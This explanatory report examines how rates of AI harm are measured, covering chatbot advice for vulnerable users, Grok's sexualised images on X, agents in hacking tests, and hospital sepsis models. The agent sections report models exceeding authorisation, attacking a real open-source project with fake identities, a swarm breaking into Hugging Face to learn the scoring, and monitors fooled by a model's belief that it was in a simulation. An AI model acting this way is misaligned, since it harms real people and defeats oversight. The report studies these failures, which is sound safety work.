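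The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction, because the instructions partly created the gap. They allowed o3 to score advice for highly vulnerable users one point lower than the other rules suggested, and advice for users with low vulnerability one point higher. If o3 always used this option, it accounts for about half of the two-point drop between generic and highly vulnerable users, and could account for the entire increase for users with low vulnerability.

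The comparison is cleaner for users with medium vulnerability, because no such adjustment applied to them. Their scores were 0.5 to 1.0 points below the generic ones for health, but only 0.1 to 0.3 points below for finance. Knowing the user appears to lower the safety scores of health advice even without the adjustment, though by less than in the headline result.

Nobody checked o3's scores against the judgement of human experts, and at least one of the published examples is debatable. In it, a single father on $18,000 a year, with credit card debt and no savings, asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues call the advice to put the money in a savings account damaging, because his debt costs more than the account would earn. But the answer recommends the account only as a temporary step before paying off expensive debt, which a financial adviser might well consider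 sensible.

### Adding facts about the user to the prompt

People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, which might close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from a profile to each question. They chose the facts in two ways, by asking professionals which were most relevant to safe advice and by asking regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention.

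For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4. With the five most relevant facts, the gap between the two kinds of grading shrank by 49% to 62% for finance and by over a third for health. It remained significantly larger for health:

| Model and field | Gap with no facts | Gap with five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 1.88 | 0.71 |
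| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 2.14 | 1.32 |

These gaps appear to be averages of absolute differences, so they can't reach zero if individual scores vary. Even for users with low vulnerability, the gap with five facts was 0.7 to 0.8. In finance, five facts removed most of the gap above that level, which is more than the "minimal impact" that Kempermann and colleagues describe. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because the generic grader could now read the added facts in the prompt and lower its score.

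It made no significant difference whether professionals or users chose the facts, but the two lists were so similar that this is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the professionals' rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

### Why the user population is part of the rate

Some outputs, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, are dangerous no matter who receives them. But the same weight-loss advice can help one user and harm another. For advice like this, a rate of harmful outputs is undefined until the analyst specifies who the users are.

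Suppose that a chatbot's financial advice is harmful to 2% of users with low vulnerability, 15% of those with medium vulnerability and 60% of those with high vulnerability. If these groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of its users, the overall rate is about 8%. If a charity offers the same chatbot, giving identical answers, to people in debt, and the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the rate is about 35%.

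Generic grading also assumes a typical user without specifying who that is. In the study, for example, GPT-5's generic score of 5.08 for health advice matches the average for a hypothetical group of 88% low-vulnerability and 12% high-vulnerability users. Developers can avoid this assumption by defining harm from the text alone, for example as "gives a diet plan without first asking about eating disorders". That makes the rate easier to compare between populations, but it counts many replies that hurt nobody.

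The scores in *Safe for Whom?* can't be converted into a real-world rate of harm, because nobody knows what share of chatbot users resembles each profile. The professionals invented profiles that clearly fit each vulnerability level, and the high-vulnerability profiles combine several serious problems. Real users are more varied, and may ask different questions or ignore the answers.

### The privacy cost of knowing who the users are

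To measure those shares, a company would have to find out about its users' health, money and families. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) want companies to collect more information on users' social groups to find out which groups a model serves badly. They also warn that this information can expose people, especially non-citizens and queer people, to surveillance. Inferring the information from conversations carries the same risk as asking for it.

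They recommend that companies collect only the characteristics they need, keep them separate from other data, and let only auditors and public agencies see the demographic details. Collecting few characteristics also keeps groups large enough to study. If each of the 14 facts in Kempermann's profiles had only three possible values, there would be almost 4.8 million combinations. Many users would be identifiable from their combination alone, and most groups would be too small to measure their rate of harm.

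Anthropic's approach protects privacy better but leaves important questions open. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over time or tell whether the users had changed. They also had to study the trend through ratings because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations. Their grader would miss vulnerable people who don't mention their situation, such as someone recovering from anorexia who asks only how to lose weight.

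A company could instead ask a random sample of users a few questions about their circumstances and link the answers to grades, without keeping the conversations. That would give approximate shares for each group while intruding much less on users' privacy. But people in crisis, or with something to hide from an employer or the authorities, may be the least likely to answer.

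## Grok: estimating the share of sexualised images from outside the company

Only Anthropic could sample Claude's conversations, because nobody else has them. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is easier to study on the social network X, where its account replies publicly to users' posts and includes the images it makes. Anyone able to collect those replies can estimate a production rate without xAI's help.

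In late December 2025, users began flooding Grok's account with requests to turn photos of women and children into sexualised images. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of how many such images resulted. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children in 11 days.

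### From 20,000 images to 3 million

CCDH's counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count every image the account posted from 29 December to 8 January, which was about 4.62 million.
2. Draw 20,000 of them at random.
3. Grade each one. CCDH did this with the help of AI and found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65.0%.
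4. Multiply this share by the total: 0.65 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.00 million.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different share. If p is the share and n the number of images in the sample, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.34 percentage points

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 64.3% to 65.6%, or from 2.97 to 3.03 million images. CCDH graded only one image in 231, but this hardly affects the precision, which depends on the size of the sample rather than the fraction of the total it covers.

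The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Chance alone could easily have made the count 81 or 121, so the interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. That is roughly 20% either way, compared with 1% for all sexualised images.

The Times graded far more images, 525,000 from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether those were sexual, and people checked a selection. If these images were a random sample, the 95% interval around the Times' 41% would be about 0.1 percentage points either way. The two estimates are 24 points apart, so sampling error explains almost none of the difference.

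### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because the Times counted only women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 53% of about 20,000 Grok images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. If women also made up 81% of CCDH's sexualised images, counting only women would lower its estimate from 65% to about 53%, which would close half of the gap.

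Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each grader defined a sexualised image. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. The Times links its method to OpenAI's moderation tool, which may not flag an ordinary swimsuit picture as sexual. The Times also calls its 41% figure conservative, which makes it a minimum under a narrow definition. CCDH's 65% is a best estimate under a broad definition, so both figures could be right.

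Errors in grading could also matter more than sampling. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its grader. This score combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases)

If the score holds for the 20,000 images and every error was a false alarm, the true share was about 59%. If every error was a missed case, it was about 72%. The true share is probably nearer the middle, because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but this range is ten times as wide as the one from sampling. Grading all 4.62 million images would remove the sampling error but would not reduce the grading errors.

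The time window has a smaller effect. CCDH's period includes two more days than the Times', and its total is about 0.2 million images higher. CCDH's share for the Times' nine days would be about 63% if all of those extra images were sexualised and about 68% if none were. The window therefore cannot explain the gap between 41% and 65%, although it could change CCDH's count of sexualised images by up to 0.2 million, several times the sampling error of 0.03 million.

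Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the account's posts in early January. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that she estimated 85% of the account's images were sexualised.

| Estimate | Images from | What counted | Share |
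|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

Oh's share is the highest, but her hourly count is lower than the averages implied by the other two totals, about 8,300 for the Times and 11,400 for CCDH. If her share and her count describe the same day, she saw about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the Times' total implies about 20,000. In that case, either the day was unusually quiet or her collection missed many posts. On 31 December Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found only about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute "in the observed image stream", as Indicator reported.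 CCDH's estimate averages 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and a count from a partial stream can't be compared with an estimate for the whole account.

The figures for children also differ because the definitions differ. AI Forensics classed 2% of images as showing someone aged 18 or under, about four times CCDH's share. The 2% includes children in ordinary clothes, so multiplying it by 4.62 million would greatly overstate the number of sexualised images of children.

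None of these shares measures consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Many probably were, and AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, which fits with users altering strangers' photos. But some users asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, and nobody has estimated how many.

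### What the denominator leaves out

The denominator in these estimates is the number of images that one account posted publicly. It doesn't include requests that Grok refused, so the share depends on what users asked for as well as on how well the safeguards worked.

Suppose users send 1,000 requests, of which 800 are for sexualised images. If Grok fulfils them all, 80% of its images are sexualised. If it refuses half of the 800, it posts 400 sexualised images and 200 others, and the share is 67%. A safeguard that stops half of the harmful requests therefore lowers the share by only 13 percentage points. To measure the safeguard itself, researchers would have to match each request to its outcome. AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images, but dividing the number of images by the number of requests would give a compliance rate only if the images were generated from those same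 requests.

An image count also doesn't show how many users and targets were involved. A rate per woman posting photos on X would better estimate the risk of becoming a target, but neither that rate nor a rate per user exists.

Growth in use explains most of the growth in the number of sexualised images. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk drew attention to the feature with images of his own, and 14 times as many in the next nine days. AI Forensics' sample includes images from before and after that date, so the share that was sexualised beforehand is uncertain. If that share was already near half, it could at most have doubled, and the rest of the increase must have come from people making more images.

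### After X restricted the feature

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer let any user generate images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The organisation takes the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards.

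The users had changed too. Before the first restriction, verified accounts made 22% of the images, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. AI Forensics doesn't give separate shares for verified and other users, so a mix shift could in principle explain the whole fall. If 10% of verified users' images had always been in the category, the other users' share must have been about 65% to produce the original 53%:

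0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

Removing everyone else would then leave 10% with no change in the system. It seems unlikely that paying users behaved so differently, but the published figures don't rule it out. In the same two weeks, Musk also threatened users who made illegal content, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and a fad that began around New Year may have faded by itself. X could isolate the effect of the safeguards by comparing how often Grok fulfilled the same kinds of request from the same verified users before and after.

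Outputs can also change so that they fall just outside a definition. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A grader looking for "minimal attire" might not count these images, but one using CCDH's broader definition might.

The restrictions applied to the public account, not to the separate Grok app. The app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Users turned away on X could have moved to the app, where outsiders could not count their images. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was sexually explicit, and more so than on X. It doesn't present the conversations as a random sample,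 so the result can't serve as a rate for private use.

In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok with their own prompts. The public account no longer produced images on the earlier scale, but the chatbot still made sexualised images in private, even after the reporters warned that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated (Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*). Because the reporters chose the prompts, the test doesn't measure how often Grok produces such images in ordinary use.

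*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked UK users of the separate chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. A rate measured in the app in February would therefore be a poor guide to private use in Britain now.

### Why the figures cannot rank image generators

Grok's images on X are public by default, while most image generators show theirs only to the person who asked. Suppose another generator makes 10 million private images a day and 5% are sexualised. That would be 500,000 sexualised images a day, compared with CCDH's estimate of about 270,000 for Grok's account. The other generator would have a far lower rate than Grok but a higher total, and people outside the company would know neither figure because they would see hardly any of the images.

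Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, a website that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the Grok images were made in nine days, whereas the videos had built up on the site over time, and many of the images were less explicit. Sending identical requests to several generators would compare their safeguards more fairly, but ranking them by the rate at which they produce sexualised images would still require their logs.

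Two products that generate sexualised images at the same rate might not cause the same amount of harm. Grok often posted an altered photo as a reply to the woman who had shared the original, where her friends and colleagues could see it. The same image made in a private app may never reach anyone but its maker, though the maker can still share it.

AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough to get these images from Grok. This finding is evidence against Grok's safeguards even without a ranking.

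### What the companies and regulators said about the numbers

X and xAI did not respond to the Times' questions. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but he didn't mention the images. xAI repeatedly replied to Reuters' detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, which includes images of children in revealing clothing.

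Outsiders can make such estimates only while they can collect posts. The Times got its total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, says X blocked its research on sexualised images.

Regulators have mostly repeated the outside figures. In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited news organisations as reporting "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes" of real people. That claim is stronger than CCDH's estimate, which includes swimwear and doesn't establish that the people were real. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he also cited researchers who put the rate at well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour.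 He found that both companies had broken the law, but his investigation concerned consent and appropriate use of personal information, so he didn't need an exact rate.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had not decided by October 2026 whether X broke the law. It has used its formal powers to gather information about how X assessed risks, handled users' reports and made moderation decisions. A regulator could use the same kind of powers to obtain the missing counts of refusals, private images and users. Some of that data may survive, because the European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026.

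## AI agents that exceeded their limits: what test counts say about ordinary use

Outsiders could count Grok's images because X showed them publicly, but they can't see most of what AI agents do. These agents carry out long tasks by running programs and using the internet. In July 2026, agents in several tests of hacking skill went beyond what their operators had authorised and targeted real people and companies. Most of the available figures on how often agents do this come from those tests, but few customers give agents hacking tasks.

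### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked seven models to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

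Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of the actions over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two over 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in a single run.

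| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how AISI divided the runs among the seven models. If AISI had run each model the same number of times and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

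If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation also assumes the runs were independent, which they were not, because later agents found and used instructions that one agent had left for reusing its accounts. AISI adds that the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so it is better to compare the share of runs than the number of actions.

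### Why the rate belongs to the test

AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

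In later experiments, Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript of the most serious case, and the results depended heavily on the conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. When the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to warn that it could harm real people, its rate fell to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once an attack was under way, however, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real.

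None of these percentages measures the chance that Mythos 5 will attack someone during a task, because the researchers chose a starting point shortly before an attack. AISI also found warnings less effective in its own experiments. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 often continued after AISI repeatedly told it the targets were real people outside the test.

The starting point also mattered for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes AISI tests in which the model didn't sabotage ordinary research tasks. When AISI started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors did.

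The overall rate in ordinary use is a weighted average of the rate in sessions like AISI's test and the rate in all other sessions. Suppose one customer session in 100,000 resembled the test, with the same mix of models and no safeguards. Those sessions would add 0.00001 × 8.2%, or about 0.8 cases per million sessions, to the overall rate. AISI's test doesn't measure the true share of such sessions or the rate in the other 99,999, where people ask for help with a spreadsheet or a website.

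### One attack or 700

Dependence is a much larger problem in OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to learn how the test was scored.

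The share of agents that took part depends on the denominator:

- Of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, at most about 3.5% joined the attack.
- Of the 1,200 on the message board, about 58% joined.
- Of the 533 active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% joined.

The margin of error on the last figure is probably wider than the 2.5 percentage points or so either way that 533 independent observations would give, because these agents didn't act independently. They read the same messages and gave each other assignments, so one agent's behavior could affect another's. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinator.

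Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, which is 0 if they behave independently and 1 if they all behave the same way. For one group of 533 with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 533 ÷ 267, or about two. With a correlation of 0.05, it is still only about 19. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a single swarm because they need to see how much behaviour varies between swarms.

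The same correction applies to AISI's runs, although the agents there had much less contact. If the 122 runs behaved like groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would carry as much information as about 44 independent runs, and the interval around 8.2% would widen to roughly 3% to 20%.

Whether to count one event or 700 depends on the purpose. Hugging Face suffered one attack, but The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible. An analyst studying whether an agent will join after finding such a board should count agents, while allowing for the fact that they did not act independently. The analyst should count batches to estimate how often launching a large batch of agents leads to an attack.

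Frequent small failures and a rare mass failure can produce the same rate per agent. Suppose a company launches 1,000 agents a week. In one case, each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking someone, so there is about one attack a week. In the other, there is a one in 1,000 chance each week that all 1,000 agents attack together, and otherwise none do. The average rate per agent is the same, but in the second case the company would have a 95% chance of getting through a year without an incident, so a clean record would be weak evidence about the size of the risk.

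### Anthropic's search for similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems while trying to solve simulated exercises. The three incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, four of them against the same organisation. That is 4.3 affected runs, or 2.1 incidents, per 100,000. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts all three incidents in a single entry.

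In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which found no other case of similar or greater severity. Seven affected runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold, even though Anthropic had found one more affected run, because such an attack was much less likely in the added transcripts.

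The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which a misconfiguration gave Claude open internet access. All four incidents occurred in tests that had this fault and were built by the same outside partner. The July disclosure doesn't report how many of the 141,006 runs had the fault. If 1,000 did, for example, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

The wider search is reassuring only if it catches most cases. It found all four known incidents again, but a search that misses half of all cases would still do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

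### Runs, actions and sessions

The published rates use different units and definitions, so nobody can rank them as they stand:

| Figure | What counts as a case | Unit of exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | At least one unsanctioned action | Run of a hacking exercise | 8.2% |
| Anthropic, July | Access to a real organisation's systems | Test run reviewed | 0.0043% |
| Anthropic, later search | Access to a real organisation's systems | Transcript searched | 0.0000015% |
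| Wijk and colleagues | Taking part in the attack | Agent on the message board | about 58% |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's July figure. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI also gave models internet access in every run, while Anthropic told its models they had none.

A run is also much longer than most chatbot sessions. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If an agent had a 20% chance of exceeding its authority during a 20-hour run, its risk per hour would be about 1.1%, assuming the risk was constant. The risk is probably lower early in a run, because agents in several of these cases turned to real targets only after the intended route had failed. The hourly average would then exaggerate the risk of a ten-minute session.

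Developers publish rates from other tests in system cards, the reports released with new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a "destructive production eval" of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Despite the eval's name, these failures were elicited in a test, so the rates don't measure how often the models fail in production. The 8.2% for Opus 4.6 matches the rate in AISI's runs by coincidence.

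None of these figures measures how often agents take unauthorised actions when customers use them. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in customer use, because customers aren't instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its released models have additional safeguards. That judgement is plausible, but it isn't a measured rate. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but the absence of reports is weak evidence because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions are closer to ordinary work, but they came from its own employees.

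A developer could measure the rate by sampling customers' sessions and reporting separate figures for agents with different permissions. The 3/n limit used for ChatGPT's samples applies here too, so the developer would need about 3 million independent sessions without a case to show that the rate is below one in a million.

### What a test incident can show without a rate

AISI argues that the behaviour warrants attention simply because it was "possible, sustained, and new". The argument is strong because one case is enough to disprove a claim that agents can't or won't do something. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the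 Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The warning is useful whether or not the agents knew their targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the test isn't real.

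In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through training or because they detect that they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

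Tests can also underestimate how often a failure occurs because they leave out the conditions that cause it. Anthropic's checks of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its rules.

Some decisions don't require knowing how often a harm occurs. After the incident, AISI decided that its staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, an easy precaution against a harm that had nearly occurred. But an insurer setting premiums for companies that use coding agents would need to know how often those agents exceed their authority in ordinary work, and the 122 runs can't provide that rate.

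## Hospitals: one AI tool, different patients and different error rates

Hospitals usually can't measure how often AI tools do harm in ordinary use. They keep detailed records of what happens to their patients, but most of those records don't show when an AI tool influenced a decision. Even with better records, the rate would depend on what the hospital counted as one use of AI.

### Three rates for the same ten events

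The same adverse events give very different rates with each of the three denominators that Santoro considers for hospitals.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient encounters in a year. Its AI tools produce 200 outputs per encounter, such as risk scores, and its clinicians make 25,000 decisions with AI advice. Ten patients suffer adverse events after one of these decisions.

| Denominator | Calculation | Adverse events per 100,000 |
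|---|---|---|
| Model output | 10 ÷ 2,000,000 | 0.5 |
| AI-assisted decision | 10 ÷ 25,000 | 40 |
| Patient encounter | 10 ÷ 10,000 | 100 |

If the hospital set its software to recalculate every score twice as often, the rate per output would halve without making any patient safer. The rate per encounter wouldn't change, but it counts a stay in which AI played a trivial part the same as one in which AI drove the main diagnosis. The rate per decision best reflects how AI affects care. Santoro thinks hospitals could measure it if electronic records flagged these decisions, but most records don't.

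None of the three rates shows whether AI caused the ten events. Doctors might consult an AI tool mainly about their sickest patients, who would do worse anyway. Santoro treats causation as a separate problem from counting, one that only a controlled comparison with unassisted care can solve.

Santoro recommends splitting the rate by patient group, which can reveal large differences. If seven of the ten events happened in the 2,000 encounters with uninsured patients, their rate would be 350 per 100,000 encounters, compared with about 38 for everyone else. US federal rules require organisations to describe a tool's training data and how they manage bias, but Santoro argues that nobody can audit these descriptions for fairness without rates for each group.

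### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Given a patient with sepsis and a patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported a figure of 76% or more in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

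In the 2021 study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, catching 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis.

Part of the gap between 63% and 76% came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

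The model's performance also varied with the patients. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in published tests ranged from 47% to 83%, on a measure where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

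### Why alerts are less often right where sepsis is rarer

In hospitals with little sepsis, a smaller share of alerts will be right because there are fewer true cases to detect. For the same reason, a grader looking for rare signs of psychosis in chat messages raises mostly false alarms.

In the 2021 study, 6.6% of stays involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 33% of those stays and 17% of the others, so 12% of alerts were right. In a hospital where only 2% of patients had sepsis, about 4% of alerts would be right with the same alert rates.

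This assumes that both alert rates are the same in every hospital. The comparison of nine hospitals suggests that they differ, because hospitals with less sepsis also have patients whose sepsis is easier to detect. The lower sepsis rate and the easier detection have opposite effects.

### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters. For each health system, they chose the alert threshold at which the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases. These are the results for the second version:

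| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Encounters without sepsis that set off an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score at which an alert went off | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alerts were right more often because its false alarm rate was much lower. With Michigan's false alarm rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. The researchers think the tool is better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient reaches hospital, which seems to have been more common at Emory and MetroHealth. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complex conditions.

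At these thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three.

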